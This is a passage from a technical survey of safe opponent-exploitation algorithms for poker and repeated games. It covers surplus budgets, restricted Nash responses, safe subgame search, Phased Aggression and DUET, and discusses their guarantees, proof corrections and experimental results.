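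The published theory needs two corrections. First, Jeary and Turrini define a prime-safe strategy as one whose worst case is at least $v'$ in every period, but their agents break this condition whenever they spend any budget. The proof instead establishes that the total over the match is at least $v'$ times the number of rounds. Second, the definition of the permitted set, PSAFE(ε), compares each candidate strategy with that candidate's own worst case, a test that every strategy passes. The pseudocode avoids this error by computing $v'$ once, from the starting strategy. With $v'$ fixed, the general argument for the account holds and covers the running total after every round.

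The printed test for EEFFE is also wrong. It multiplies the number of rounds left by the best response's worst-case payoff, but it should use the amount by which that payoff falls below $v'$. The worst-case payoff is usually negative for player 1 in Kuhn poker, so an agent with no budget would pass the test and start exploiting at once. This is probably a misprint, since the reported results look like those of an agent that waited.

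The idea could extend to games with three or more players. An equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a fixed value in these games, but every strategy still has a worst-case payoff, which is enough to keep an account of the surplus. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) suggests a different approach for such games, which generalises the restricted Nash response.

### Results in small poker games

Jeary and Turrini tested the three algorithms on two enlarged versions of Kuhn poker, one with six cards and one with four bet sizes. Their agent played 1,000 hands per match as player 1, using either a nearly exact equilibrium strategy for the full game or one translated from a smaller game. They repeated each match 40,000 times.

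The four types of opponent come from Ganzfried and Sandholm's experiments. The random opponent picks every action with equal probability. The "sophisticated" opponent stays within 0.2 of near-equilibrium probabilities at each decision. The dynamic opponent plays at random for 100 hands and then makes the best reply to the agent for the remaining 900. The fourth plays a near-equilibrium strategy throughout.

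The table gives the average payoff per hand in the six-card game for the best and worst defaults. The value of this game to player 1 is about −0.061, and the worst-case payoff of the strategy translated from the three-card game is −0.098.

| Default and algorithm | Random | Sophisticated | Dynamic | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly exact, no exploitation | 0.141 | −0.038 | −0.041 | −0.061 |
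| Nearly exact, EEFFE | 0.172 | −0.037 | −0.042 | −0.061 |
| Nearly exact, EEFEWP | 0.202 | −0.037 | −0.040 | −0.061 |
| Nearly exact, PRWYWE | 0.270 | −0.036 | −0.035 | −0.061 |
| From three cards, no exploitation | 0.036 | −0.055 | −0.085 | −0.071 |
| From three cards, EEFFE | 0.070 | −0.054 | −0.085 | −0.071 |
| From three cards, EEFEWP | 0.097 | −0.053 | −0.082 | −0.070 |
| From three cards, PRWYWE | 0.481 | −0.019 | −0.047 | −0.062 |

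With the nearly exact default, $v'$ is almost equal to $v$, so those rows are close to a test of the original rule with no seed or allowance. PRWYWE, which spends its budget at once, did best, almost doubling the default's winnings against the random opponent, while EEFEWP raised them by about 40%. The gains were larger in the game with four bet sizes, where the default won 0.239, EEFEWP 0.445 and PRWYWE 0.583. Against the sophisticated opponent in the six-card game, all three algorithms gained at most 0.002 a hand. That opponent makes only small mistakes, so the budget presumably stayed small too.

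The dynamic opponent tests the protection by playing randomly for 100 hands, which gives the agent gifts, and then switching to best replies. By the end, the agent with PRWYWE was still about 26 units above the guaranteed total, compared with 20 for the agent that never departed from its default. EEFFE did slightly worse than no exploitation, and the difference was clearer in the bet-size game. With a default translated from three bet sizes, it averaged −0.086, against −0.079 without exploitation. EEFFE waits until the end to exploit, which works poorly against an opponent who is weak only at the beginning, because by then the agent is spending its gifts against best replies. Jeary and Turrini mention that the original BEFFE had the same weakness.

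In the three-card rows, the worse default earned only 0.036 against the random opponent when left alone but 0.481 with PRWYWE, far more than the better default did. The allowance is probably the reason. The default's exploitability is about 0.037, and PRWYWE can risk that much from the first hand to choose strategies that suit the opponent. EEFEWP must keep playing the poor default until it has won enough to risk a full best response, and it earned only 0.097. The allowance also weakens the guarantee, which would have let the PRWYWE agent finish about 37 units below the value of the game over 1,000 hands.

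Jeary and Turrini's figures do not quite support their claim that EEFEWP and PRWYWE brought significant benefits against every opponent and at every level of simplification. With a nearly exact default, neither algorithm gained anything measurable against the equilibrium opponent in the six-card game, and neither could have gained much, because no strategy beats equilibrium play. With the three-card default, PRWYWE did improve the result from −0.071 to −0.062, almost the value of the game. This gain came from correcting the agent's own errors, since the opponent's play offered almost nothing to exploit.

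In the bet-size game, the published average of −0.018 for the nearly exact default without exploitation against the dynamic opponent also looks wrong. A hundred hands at 0.239 and nine hundred at −0.056 would average about −0.026, and the same calculation closely matches the published averages for all seven other defaults.

The published algorithms also assume that the agent learns the opponent's card after every hand, even when the hand ends in a fold. At a real table the budget would grow more slowly, and PRWYWE's advantage over EEFEWP might well be larger, because EEFEWP would have to wait longer before it could play a full best response.

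## Poker agents in 2026: a fixed loss limit per hand

An agent that risks only its surplus has to wait for the opponent's gifts, which may be small, rare or impossible to detect because folded cards aren't shown. Several recent poker programs instead use a fixed loss limit that renews every hand, with no carryover of any unused amount. The agent may play any strategy whose exploitability is below the limit, even if it hasn't won anything yet. It can start exploiting as soon as it has a model of the opponent, but only the length of the match caps its total loss.

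### Restricted Nash responses

To use such a limit, the agent needs strategies that do well against its model without being very exploitable. The usual source is the restricted Nash response of Johanson and colleagues, in which the opponent follows the model $m$ only with probability $p$. It is the strategy $\sigma$ that maximises

$$p\,u(\sigma,m)+(1-p)\min_{\tau}u(\sigma,\tau).$$

With $p=0$ this gives an equilibrium strategy, and with $p=1$ it gives a best response to the model. The second term falls as exploitability rises, so for any $p$ above zero, no strategy that is at least as safe as this one can do better against the model.

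Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors models its opponent as always playing Rock. For $p$ below 1/3, the solution is to play each move equally often. Between 1/3 and 2/3, it is to play Paper two thirds of the time and Rock one third, which earns 2/3 against Rock and has an exploitability of 1/3. Above 2/3, it is to play Paper every time, which has an exploitability of 1. An agent with a limit of 0.15 could use only the equal mix, except at exactly $p=1/3$, where several strategies tie. Poker strategies change more gradually with $p$.

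This compromise can work very well. In limit hold'em, a near-equilibrium program beat a weak program called A60 by 0.09 small bets per hand. A best response to a model of A60 won 2.17 against A60, and a restricted response with an exploitability of about 0.1 won 0.58. Each best response did badly against programs it was not designed for, so across eight opponents the best responses averaged between −0.15 and 0.003 small bets per hand. The restricted responses averaged between 0.04 and 0.08.

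Johanson and colleagues typically built each model from five million hands. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that with fewer than 100,000 hands, raising $p$ made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent. Their models had the opponent call in any situation without data, and the responses exploited that assumption. To fix this, Johanson and Bowling set $p$ separately for each decision, based on how much data supported the model there.

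### Checking a strategy before playing it

Li and Huang call their method confidence-scheduled restricted responses (CS-RNR). The agent starts with a near-exact equilibrium strategy and reconsiders it at checkpoints, which in an 800-hand match come after hands 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640. At each checkpoint the agent takes five steps.

1. It groups similar decisions by the opponent and computes a confidence interval for how often the opponent takes each action. The intervals come from confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the agent looks at the data. The agent flags an action only if the whole interval lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency.
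2. It builds a cautious model that uses the smallest deviation consistent with the interval. If the equilibrium frequency of raising is 20% and the interval runs from 35% to 55%, the model adds 15 percentage points.
3. It solves for a restricted response to this model, choosing $p$ from seven values between 0 and 0.9.
4. It computes the exact exploitability of the resulting strategy by finding the opponent's best reply in the original game.
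5. It plays the strategy only if the exploitability is within the limit. Otherwise it tries a smaller $p$, and at $p=0$ it returns to equilibrium play.

Step 4 does not use the opponent model, so the limit holds even if the model is wrong, apart from a small error in the computed value of the game.

The check takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, two betting rounds and 288 decision situations. Solving for a response in the same game takes 6.6 seconds. The check covers the whole game tree, so it is not yet practical for full-scale hold'em.

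### Results in Leduc hold'em

Li and Huang tested CS-RNR against 24 scripted opponents over 800 hands, with a loss limit of 0.15 chips per hand. Twelve opponents played an equilibrium strategy except for one or two serious blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The other twelve deviated slightly at every decision.

The table compares CS-RNR with three other rules and with a best response to the opponent's true strategy. When the gate rule detects a possible weakness, it tries a best response in a tenth of the hands and adopts it fully only if those hands make a profit. The plain mixture plays a best response to the model half the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. Gains are in chips per hand above the value of the game, averaged over the last fifth of the match.

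| Rule | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |
| Gate | 0.034 | 11 of 24 | not checked |
| Plain mixture | 0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |

CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as the gate, but the gate was a weak competitor. It lost to three opponents because it kept paying for trial hands without ever reaching a decision. The plain mixture gained slightly more than CS-RNR, but its exploitability reached 13.6 times the limit. The restricted response with $p$ fixed at 0.5 did almost as well as CS-RNR, and its exploitability also stayed below 0.15, although its design didn't guarantee that. Most of the profit therefore seems to come from restricted responses in general, while the check makes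 them safe to use without knowing the right $p$ beforehand.

Small deviations were hard to exploit. The fixed restricted response gained 0.370 chips per hand against the opponents with blunders but only 0.017 against the others. Li and Huang estimate that the agent would need about a thousand observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time when the equilibrium frequency is 10%. An 800-hand match provides only 40 to 155 observations for each group of decisions. In longer matches, with a somewhat different test, CS-RNR acted against five of the twelve slightly deviating opponents by 2,400 hands and seven by 5,000.

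An agent can fail to exploit even a large mistake if it comes up too rarely. In a version of Leduc with five ranks, a best response could win at least 1.30 chips per hand from each of three opponents that made blunders. CS-RNR won nothing from them in 800 hands because it almost never encountered the situations in which they blundered.

Li and Huang also audited 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents in Leduc, five-rank Leduc and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. Some opponents computed a best reply to every new strategy, and others set a trap by playing badly at first. The expected loss in a hand never exceeded the computed exploitability by more than 0.005 chips. This mostly confirms that the software works, since exploitability is by definition the most a strategy can lose on average. In the 12,000 Leduc hands, the agent never played a strategy with an exploitability above 0.069, so the audit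 did not test it near its limit.

### What the limit adds up to

A limit of 0.15 chips per hand allows an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands. At its average gain of 0.209 chips per hand, CS-RNR would need about 574 hands to earn that much. With RWYWE, which risks only expected surplus, the agent's expected total could not fall below the guaranteed total.

Losses in the audit were much smaller than 120 chips. The opponent who always found the best reply won about 0.014 chips per hand, or 11 over the match. With the limit switched off, the agent lost 1.79 chips per hand, or more than 1,400 in total. If the opponent changes strategy, new data can lead the agent back to equilibrium play, but only at a checkpoint. An opponent who started playing best replies after hand 640 could therefore win up to 24 chips in the last 160 hands.

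Rock-paper-scissors shows what each kind of budget is good for. Suppose the agent always expects Rock and plays the best strategy its budget allows. The table shows the agent's expected total after 800 rounds.

| Opponent | Surplus only | Seed of 0.15, then surplus | Limit of 0.15 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays Rock | 0 | 799 | 240 |
| Plays Scissors once, then always Rock | 0 | −0.15 | 240 |
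| Always finds the best reply | 0 | −0.15 | −120 |

The surplus-only agent never departs from the equal mix, because rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. If the model is right from the start, the agent with a seed does best. Its winnings raise its budget, and by the third round it can play Paper every time. But one wrong prediction at the start uses up the whole seed, and the agent then plays the equal mix forever. The agent with a fixed limit can never earn more than 0.30 per round, however much it has won. It can recover from early mistakes, but its possible loss grows with every round.

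### What folds hide

The agent's model also depends on what the agent can see. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and folds to a bet with 10% of strong hands and 70% of weak ones, or 40% overall. A second opponent who folds 40% of each has the same overall rate but calls with weak hands much more often, so betting a middling hand against them is more profitable. Guo calls such opponents public twins, because their visible actions have the same frequencies.

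An agent that looks only at hands that reach showdown gets a misleading picture. Hands that end in a fold never reach showdown, so the agent would estimate a folding rate of zero for both strong and weak hands. More showdown data only makes the agent more confident in the wrong estimate.

The remedy is to count calls as a share of all hands. If the opponent calls with a strong hand in 45% of the hands in which the agent bets, and the deal gives the opponent a strong hand 50% of the time, the opponent must have folded a strong hand in the other 5%. This works only if the agent bets often enough and stays in until the cards are shown. Guo calls strategies that do this "probes". Each probe's worst-case result must stay within a fixed slack of what the default guarantees, so the slack is another loss limit per hand.

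Safe observation capacity, written $\kappa$, measures how often the agent can bring about the situation it wants to observe without exceeding the slack. It counts only the agent's own choices and the deal. If $\pi$ is the probability that the opponent also plays towards that situation and does not fold there, and $w$ is the acceptable error in the estimated frequency, the number of hands required grows roughly in proportion to

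$$\frac{1}{\kappa\,\pi\,w^2}.$$

With $\kappa=0.02$, $\pi=0.25$ and $w=0.05$, the formula gives 80,000 hands before constant and logarithmic factors. It assumes that the probe can reach showdown without lowering $\kappa$ and that the agent can estimate the earlier play at least as fast. More slack increases the capacity, with diminishing returns. When the default never reaches the situation, capacity is proportional to the slack while the slack is small, so halving the slack doubles the number of hands.

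Guo tested the method on the last two betting rounds of hold'em, with a slack of 0.5 antes per hand and a million hands of data. The agent used 200,000 of those hands to look for unusual public behavior and the other 800,000 to probe it. Against an opponent who folded too often in the last round, the gain it could guarantee from the data rose from 0.485 antes per hand with public actions alone to 0.692 with probes. Its true gain rose from 0.688 to 0.810, close to the 0.828 maximum the slack allowed. With a slack of 0.1, the guaranteed gain rose from 0.174 to 0.271. These figures are lower partly because the slack also limits the strategy the agent finally plays.

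In a separate test with a public twin, the agent had no reason, based on public actions, to leave its default, which guaranteed −0.065. A routine set of probes detected the twin in all 30 runs, after which the agent could guarantee 0.655. The probes raised no false alarms in 30 control runs.

Probing on this scale suits long-term play against a fixed opponent better than a single match. At a slack of 0.5, the guarantee would allow the agent to lose up to 400,000 antes during the 800,000 probing hands. The loss limit also covers opponents who adapt, but the estimates assume that the opponent's strategy stays the same.

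### Starting from the default in use

For large games, programs usually compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then solve the part they have reached, called a subgame, in more detail during play. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, used this search to exploit opponents. Their method, Safe Exploitation Search (SES), estimates which cards the opponent is likely to hold from the play so far. It then maximises

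$$\alpha\sum_c \hat p(c)\,g(c)+(1-\alpha)\min_c g(c),$$

where $\hat p(c)$ is the estimated probability of cards $c$, and $g(c)$ is how much the new strategy reduces what an opponent holding $c$ could win. A higher $\alpha$ puts more weight on the estimate and less on the worst case.

SES has a proven bound on exploitability only when $\alpha$ is small enough. If the agent estimates that some hand is twice as likely as it would be in equilibrium, $\alpha$ must be below 1/3. The guarantee is therefore weakest against unusual opponents, who may offer the most to exploit. Liu and colleagues also suggest using SES to compute the strategies that Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms use faster, which would combine subgame search with a budget of past winnings.

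Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, replaced the weighting with a strict condition. Their method, OX-Search, also maximises the expected improvement over the opponent's likely cards, but whatever cards the opponent holds, their best reply must win no more than their best reply to the default would. The new strategy is therefore no more exploitable than the default even if the estimate is wrong, a property they call adaptation safety.

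The argument for this standard is that an agent's default strategy in a large game is already exploitable, so requiring zero exploitability when it tries to exploit an opponent would be stricter than what is required of its ordinary play. Suppose the default in rock-paper-scissors is Rock 1/4, Paper 1/2 and Scissors 1/4. It loses 1/4 per round on average to an opponent who always plays Scissors. Switching to Rock 1/2, Paper 1/4 and Scissors 1/4 wins 1/4 per round against the same opponent, and both strategies have an exploitability of 1/4.

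As in Jeary and Turrini's account, a worse default allows the agent to lose more. The agent's new strategy may also be more dangerous than an equally exploitable default, because an opponent may never find the default's weakness, while one who has deliberately misled the agent may know exactly how to beat the new strategy.

With three or more players, one opponent's gain need not be the agent's loss, and the usual proofs for subgame search fail. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, again check the finished strategy and keep the default if the strategy fails. The check limits any increase in the largest gain a single player could make by changing strategy. Without the check, search noticeably increased this largest possible gain in 12% of updates in three-player Leduc and 80% in three-player Kuhn poker. The check rejected all of these harmful updates. With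 the standard search method, it accepted 86% of updates in Leduc and 41% in Kuhn poker, so it often rejects harmless updates too.

### A budget for the whole session

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a fixed budget for the whole session. Every departure from the default uses some of the budget, and winning never refills it. The paper measures each departure by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the agent's action probabilities move from the default's. If the total divergence is at most $B$ and the session result lies between $-U$ and $U$, the agent's expected result differs from the default's against the same opponent by at most $U\sqrt{2B}$.

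Unlike RWYWE, this limits baseline regret directly, but the limit can be very loose. A player can lose up to 13 chips in a hand of Leduc, so $U$ is 10,400 for an 800-hand match. A budget of only 0.02 would permit a shortfall of about 2,080 chips, while Li and Huang's limit allows a player to fall up to 120 chips below the guaranteed value.

The budget was more useful in experiments than this bound suggests. In Leduc, removing the budget raised the average gain against weak opponents from 0.072 to 0.104 chips per hand, but increased the loss against the worst opponent from 0.013 to 0.092. Hu and colleagues also tested the earlier methods against weak opponents, where OX-Search gained 0.059, SES 0.056 and a restricted Nash response 0.041. OX-Search's exploitability was 0.041, compared with 0.016 for the default. Ge and colleagues' theorem rules out such an increase if the search meets every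 condition exactly, which a practical solver may not do.

Because the budget never refills, the agent has to decide when a departure is worth using some of it. Hu and colleagues trained the agent to estimate how much it could earn later with the remaining budget. In a test where the best opportunities came late, the agent had used 22% of its budget before they began and had enough left for 78% of them. A version that ignored the future had used 33% and had enough left for 63%.

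## Exploiting opponents after staking one unit

A small seed lets an agent start exploiting before it has won anything, but in the rock-paper-scissors comparison above, one wrong prediction used up a seed of 0.15 for good. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) presents Phased Aggression, an algorithm that makes a seed last. It mixes the safe default with a learning algorithm. At first the learner has so little weight that its mistakes over the whole match would lose at most one unit. The weight doubles only after the learner has beaten the default by enough to cover the larger possible losses.

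Müller and colleagues extended the method to an agent that sees only its own payoff. The resulting algorithm, mentioned earlier, loses at most one unit in expectation relative to its safe strategy.

### Why ordinary learners fall behind the default

Even-Dar and colleagues studied an agent that divides its weight among several options and sees what every option earned after each round. Over $T$ rounds, Hedge and similar algorithms keep regret against the best option to the order of $\sqrt{T}$. They can also earn that much less than the average of the options, which the agent could match exactly by keeping its weights equal.

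Suppose there are two options. The first earns 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, and the second does the opposite. A learner starts with equal weights and earns 1/2. It then shifts about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of its weight towards the first option, just before the second option earns 1. Over 10,000 rounds the shift is about 0.01, so the learner loses 0.01 in each of 5,000 pairs of rounds and ends 50 units behind both options, which have earned the same total.

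Smaller shifts reduce this loss but also slow learning. Even-Dar and colleagues studied algorithms that, like Hedge, set the weights on two options using only the difference between the options' totals. For any such algorithm, the worst-case regret against the best option multiplied by the worst-case regret against the average is at least of order $T$. If such an algorithm never loses more than a constant to the average, its worst-case regret against the best option must therefore be proportional to $T$, which means it does not learn.

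### How each phase pays for the next

Phased Aggression avoids this trade-off by restarting its learner. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and $R$ is an upper limit on the learner's regret over $T$ rounds. The agent proceeds as follows.

1. Start a fresh learner with weight $\alpha=1/R$.
2. In each round, play the learner's strategy with probability $\alpha$ and the default otherwise.
3. When the best fixed strategy has beaten the default by at least $2R$ since the phase began, double $\alpha$ and restart the learner.
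4. Once $\alpha$ reaches 1, run the learner alone until the end.

In phase $k$ the weight is $\alpha_k=2^{k-1}/R$. The agent can fall behind the default only through the learner's share of its play. The learner never falls more than $R$ behind any fixed strategy, including the default, so the phase can lose at most

$$\alpha_k R=2^{k-1}.$$

A phase ends only when the best fixed strategy is at least $2R$ ahead of the default. The learner is within $R$ of that strategy, so it has itself beaten the default by at least $R$. With weight $\alpha_k$ on the learner, the agent has gained at least $2^{k-1}$. If the match ends during phase $k$, the total baseline regret is therefore at most

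$$2^{k-1}-\bigl(1+2+4+\dots+2^{k-2}\bigr)=2^{k-1}-\bigl(2^{k-1}-1\bigr)=1.$$

This is the general account with a seed of 1 and no allowances, updated after each phase instead of each round. After $k-1$ completed phases the budget is at least $2^{k-1}$, which is the most that phase $k$ could lose. The argument also covers a match that stops early, so the guarantee is uniform in time, but the agent needs to know $T$ in advance to set $R$.

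Unlike RWYWE, Phased Aggression counts only what the agent earns beyond what the default would have earned against the same moves, so it never risks gifts that the default would have kept. Under this count, an agent with no seed could never depart from the default, but a seed of one unit is enough to let it begin.

This protection weakens the other guarantee. Regret against the best option can reach about $2R$ in every phase, or $2R(\log_2 R+1)$ in total, whereas the learner alone would have kept it to $R$. Even-Dar and colleagues showed that some weakening is unavoidable, because any algorithm whose regret against the best option is of order $\sqrt{T}$ must, on some sequence, lose an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$ to the average. Allowing slightly more regret against the best option, up to $\sqrt{T\log T}/10$, still forces a loss to the average that grows at least as fast as $T^{0.02}$.

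They also gave a version without restarts, called D-Prod. It treats the default as one more option, gives it nearly all the initial weight, and updates the other options' weights by how much each earns above the default. With three options and 10,000 rounds, the default starts with about 99% of the weight. D-Prod's loss relative to the default again stays below a constant.

### An agent that sees only its own payoff

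In rock-paper-scissors, the agent sees the opponent's move and can work out what every reply would have earned, whereas in a bandit problem it learns only what its own action earned. Müller and colleagues noted that Phased Aggression therefore applies directly to games like rock-paper-scissors, although they knew of no earlier work that had made the connection.

Müller and colleagues fill in the missing payoffs with importance weighting. They work with costs, so lower is better. After each round, the agent divides the observed cost by the probability with which it chose that action and records zero for every other action. If an action has a cost of 0.5 and the agent plays it a third of the time, the recorded cost is 1.5 in a third of the rounds and zero in the rest, which averages to 0.5.

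Dividing by a very small probability would make these estimates erratic. But if the default plays every action with probability at least $\delta$ and keeps at least half the weight, the agent plays every action with probability at least $\delta/2$, so no estimate exceeds $2/\delta$. Because the default already randomizes over every action, the agent explores without additional loss relative to the default.

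With $A$ actions, the published setting is

$$R=\frac{1}{\delta}\sqrt{2T\ln A}.$$

With 10,000 rounds and three actions that the default plays equally often, $\delta=1/3$ and $R$ is about 445. The learner starts with a weight of about 0.002, or roughly one round in 445, and the match has at most 10 phases.

| Phase | Weight on the learner | Budget at the start | Most the phase can lose | Least it gains if completed |
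|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0022 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0045 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.0090 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.072 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| 10 | 1 | 512 | 445 | – |

These amounts hold for the estimated costs in the first nine phases and in expectation for the tenth. The estimates are right on average, so the expected loss relative to the default is at most 1. The loss in an unlucky match can be larger.

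The unit is measured on a scale where per-round losses run from 0 to 1. Payoffs in rock-paper-scissors run from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide, so the agent is guaranteed to lose at most two stakes. In a zero-sum game whose value is not zero, the agent loses at most one unit more than an equilibrium player would.

The proof also mistakenly adds two terms that each equal $R$ and reports the sum as $R$, so the learner's regret could be up to $2R$. With that larger limit, a completed phase need not produce any gain, so earlier phases may not offset losses in later ones. Doubling $R$ fixes the proof without changing the stated growth rates. In the example, $R$ becomes 889 and the number of phases rises to 11.

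### What one unit buys

An agent that risks only its surplus wins nothing against an opponent who always plays Rock. The agent of Müller and colleagues has regret of order $\sqrt{T}/\delta$ relative to the best fixed reply, up to logarithmic factors. Always playing Paper would win $T$ units over $T$ rounds, so the agent's winnings must eventually grow in proportion to $T$.

"Eventually" can mean many rounds, and at 10,000 the guarantee does not ensure any profit. On the cost scale, Paper beats the default by 5,000 units over those rounds, but the bound permits regret of about 890 in each of ten phases. By a rough calculation, Paper gains half a cost unit per round on the default, so it needs about 1,780 rounds to get $2R$ ahead and end a phase. After 10,000 rounds the agent is still in phase 6, with 7% of its weight on the learner.

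The table extends this calculation to longer matches, leaving out random fluctuations. It uses the published $R$ for an agent that sees only its own payoff, and the smaller limit $\sqrt{2T\ln 3}$ for one that sees the opponent's moves.

| Rounds | Share of possible winnings, seeing the opponent's moves | Share, seeing only its own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 59% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 42% |
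| 1,000,000 | 94% | 78% |

Information has a large effect because a better-informed learner has a smaller $R$ and can complete its phases sooner. Constant factors also matter, since doubling $R$, as the proof requires, reduces the last column to about 1% at 100,000 rounds and 55% at a million.

An unprotected learner would do much better against this opponent. Exp3, the algorithm that takes over in the last phase, would win more than 95% of the possible amount in 10,000 rounds. But if the opponent turned out to be dangerous, it could fall about 257 units behind the default without violating its guarantee.

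The agent could also choose a stake between these extremes. With a seed of $s$, the learner starts at weight $s/R$, each amount in the derivation is multiplied by $s$, and the total loss is at most $s$. Reducing the seed from 1 to 0.01 adds only about seven phases, because the weight doubles each phase. In the long run, then, having a seed matters more than its size, but the size has a larger effect in a match of fixed length. Over 10,000 rounds against Rock, with the published $R$, a seed of 64 units would raise the agent's share from 1% to about half.

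This is much slower than in the five-round example, where the agent could have been fully exploiting Rock within a handful of rounds. That agent suspected from the start that its opponent favored Rock, and it staked its whole budget on that guess. Phased Aggression works without an initial suspicion about the opponent, and no single wrong guess can use up its seed.

The agent is promised winnings only against opponents whose play does not depend on its own. An opponent could play Rock while the learner has little weight and switch to the equal mix once the weight grows. The agent would still lose no more than its seed, but it would have nothing to exploit. Müller and colleagues leave open how far similar guarantees are possible against opponents who adapt.

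### Defaults that never try something

The agent can learn with little loss in rock-paper-scissors because the equal mix already tries every move. A default that always takes the same action reveals nothing about the others. In *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) proved that keeping regret against such a default very low forces high regret against another action. If an agent choosing among $K$ actions over $T$ rounds has worst-case regret $B$ against one of them, its worst-case regret against some other action is at least of order $TK/B$.

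An example with two actions shows why. Suppose the alternative to the default is worse by $\varepsilon$ per round. An agent that may lose only $B$ can try it about $B/\varepsilon$ times. With noisy rewards, the agent needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials to tell whether the alternative is worse or better by $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/B$, the agent reaches its loss limit before it can tell. It must therefore keep to the default even when the alternative is better, and it forgoes about $T/B$ over the match by doing so.

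When $B$ is constant, that amount is proportional to $T$. An agent with a permissible loss of order $\sqrt{T}$ can treat all its actions alike, but any reduction in the loss for one action increases the loss for another. Lattimore contrasted this with full information, where an agent can have constant regret against one option with little extra regret against the rest, and called the bandit result "elegant, but disappointing". The proof depends on noise, because if rewards never varied, a single trial of an action would reveal its value.

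The requirement that the default play every action therefore matters, and so does how often it plays the rarest one. Müller and colleagues proved that, for some defaults, an agent with constant baseline regret must have regret of at least order $\sqrt{T/\delta}$ against the best strategy. Their algorithm achieves $\sqrt{T}/\delta$, which is 10 times larger for a default that plays one action 1% of the time. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, such a default gives an $R$ of about 14,800, and the agent could not complete one phase.

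If the costs come from fixed distributions instead of an opponent, a different algorithm closes this gap, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with $\sqrt{T}$. It keeps a confidence interval for the cost of each action. In each round it picks the strategy that most improves on its current one under the least favorable costs within those intervals. It starts from the default, so it can do worse than the default only if an interval is wrong. Müller and colleagues make that so unlikely that the expected loss stays below one unit.

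If an agent's default never uses some actions, the agent can run the algorithm on only the actions the default does use, and the one-unit guarantee still holds. Its winnings grow in proportion to $T$ only if those actions are enough to exploit the opponent. If the default always plays the same action, there is nothing to learn.

### Kuhn poker

Müller and colleagues also proved a version for games with several decisions and hidden information, where the agent sees only the situations it reaches and the losses it incurs. The agent uses importance weighting for each situation and action, dividing the observed loss by the probability that its own choices lead there. The resulting estimates are right on average whatever the opponent was holding, so the agent doesn't have to assume the worst about cards that stayed hidden, as it did when tracking its surplus in the poker section.

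The condition on the default becomes much harder to meet in long games. Now $\delta$ is the smallest probability with which the default's own choices lead to any given decision and then any given action. A default that picks evenly between two actions at each of ten successive decisions has a $\delta$ of at most 1/1,024.

The experiments used Kuhn poker over 1,000 hands, with each match repeated five times. Each player was equally likely to act first, which made the game symmetric. The game's equilibrium strategy never uses some actions, so the agent chose only among the others, which gives $\delta=1/3$. Müller and colleagues compared the agent with equilibrium play and with online mirror descent, an ordinary learning algorithm from the same family as Hedge.

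When the three played each other, the phased agent and the equilibrium player lost nothing, and both won a significant amount from the ordinary learner. Against weak opponents the results depended on the weakness:

- One opponent played the equilibrium strategy except that it always bet with a Jack. Equilibrium play won nothing from it. The phased agent also won little at first, then began to exploit it almost as well as possible.
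- Another bet or called with a King or Queen and never with a Jack. Equilibrium play won something, but less than it could have. The phased agent again started slowly and then won at about the same rate as the ordinary learner, which had lost money early on.
- Others played at random in some hands and by the equilibrium strategy in the rest. With 5% random hands, the ordinary learner lost money throughout, while the phased agent won slightly more than equilibrium play. With 50%, the ordinary learner eventually overtook the phased agent because it could use the omitted actions.

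The value of a seed is especially clear against the first opponent, which gave the equilibrium player no gifts. An agent that started from the equilibrium strategy and risked only its surplus would have had no surplus to risk.

These results illustrate the method more than they confirm its guarantee. The agent could not have completed its first phase within 1,000 hands using the published formula for $R$, so it evidently ran with less cautious settings, for which the proof does not limit the loss to one unit.

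### Giving up the constant for a logarithm

Phased Aggression requires the length of the match in advance, and it plays cautiously even when the problem turns out to be easy. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) removed both limitations with an algorithm called DUET, described in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*. In exchange, the agent's possible loss relative to the default grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

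DUET is for problems in which each action is a bundle of smaller choices, or arms. A driver who picks a route, for example, finds out how long each road on it took. The default doesn't have to use every route, but each road must appear on some route it uses. Suppose there are three arms, and the default picks arms 1 and 2 half the time and arms 2 and 3 otherwise. It never picks arms 1 and 3 together, but the agent can estimate that bundle's loss from the other two bundles.

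Without a known length, the agent has no fixed $R$ to start from. DUET begins with a small guess and gives the learner half the weight. After each round it runs two tests:

- If the learner's estimated regret exceeds the current $R$, the guess was too low. DUET doubles $R$, lowers the learner's weight again and starts a new stage.
- Otherwise, if the default has fallen more than $4R$ behind the best fixed action, DUET doubles the learner's weight and starts a new phase within the same stage.

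The account within a stage works much as before. Let $L$ be the most that any bundle can cost in one round. Phase $k$ can lose at most $2L\cdot2^{k-1}$ to the default, and each completed phase $j$ has gained at least $3L\cdot2^{j-1}$. Adding these up leaves a loss of at most

$$2L\cdot 2^{k-1}-3L\,(2^{k-1}-1)=3L-L\cdot 2^{k-1}\le 2L.$$

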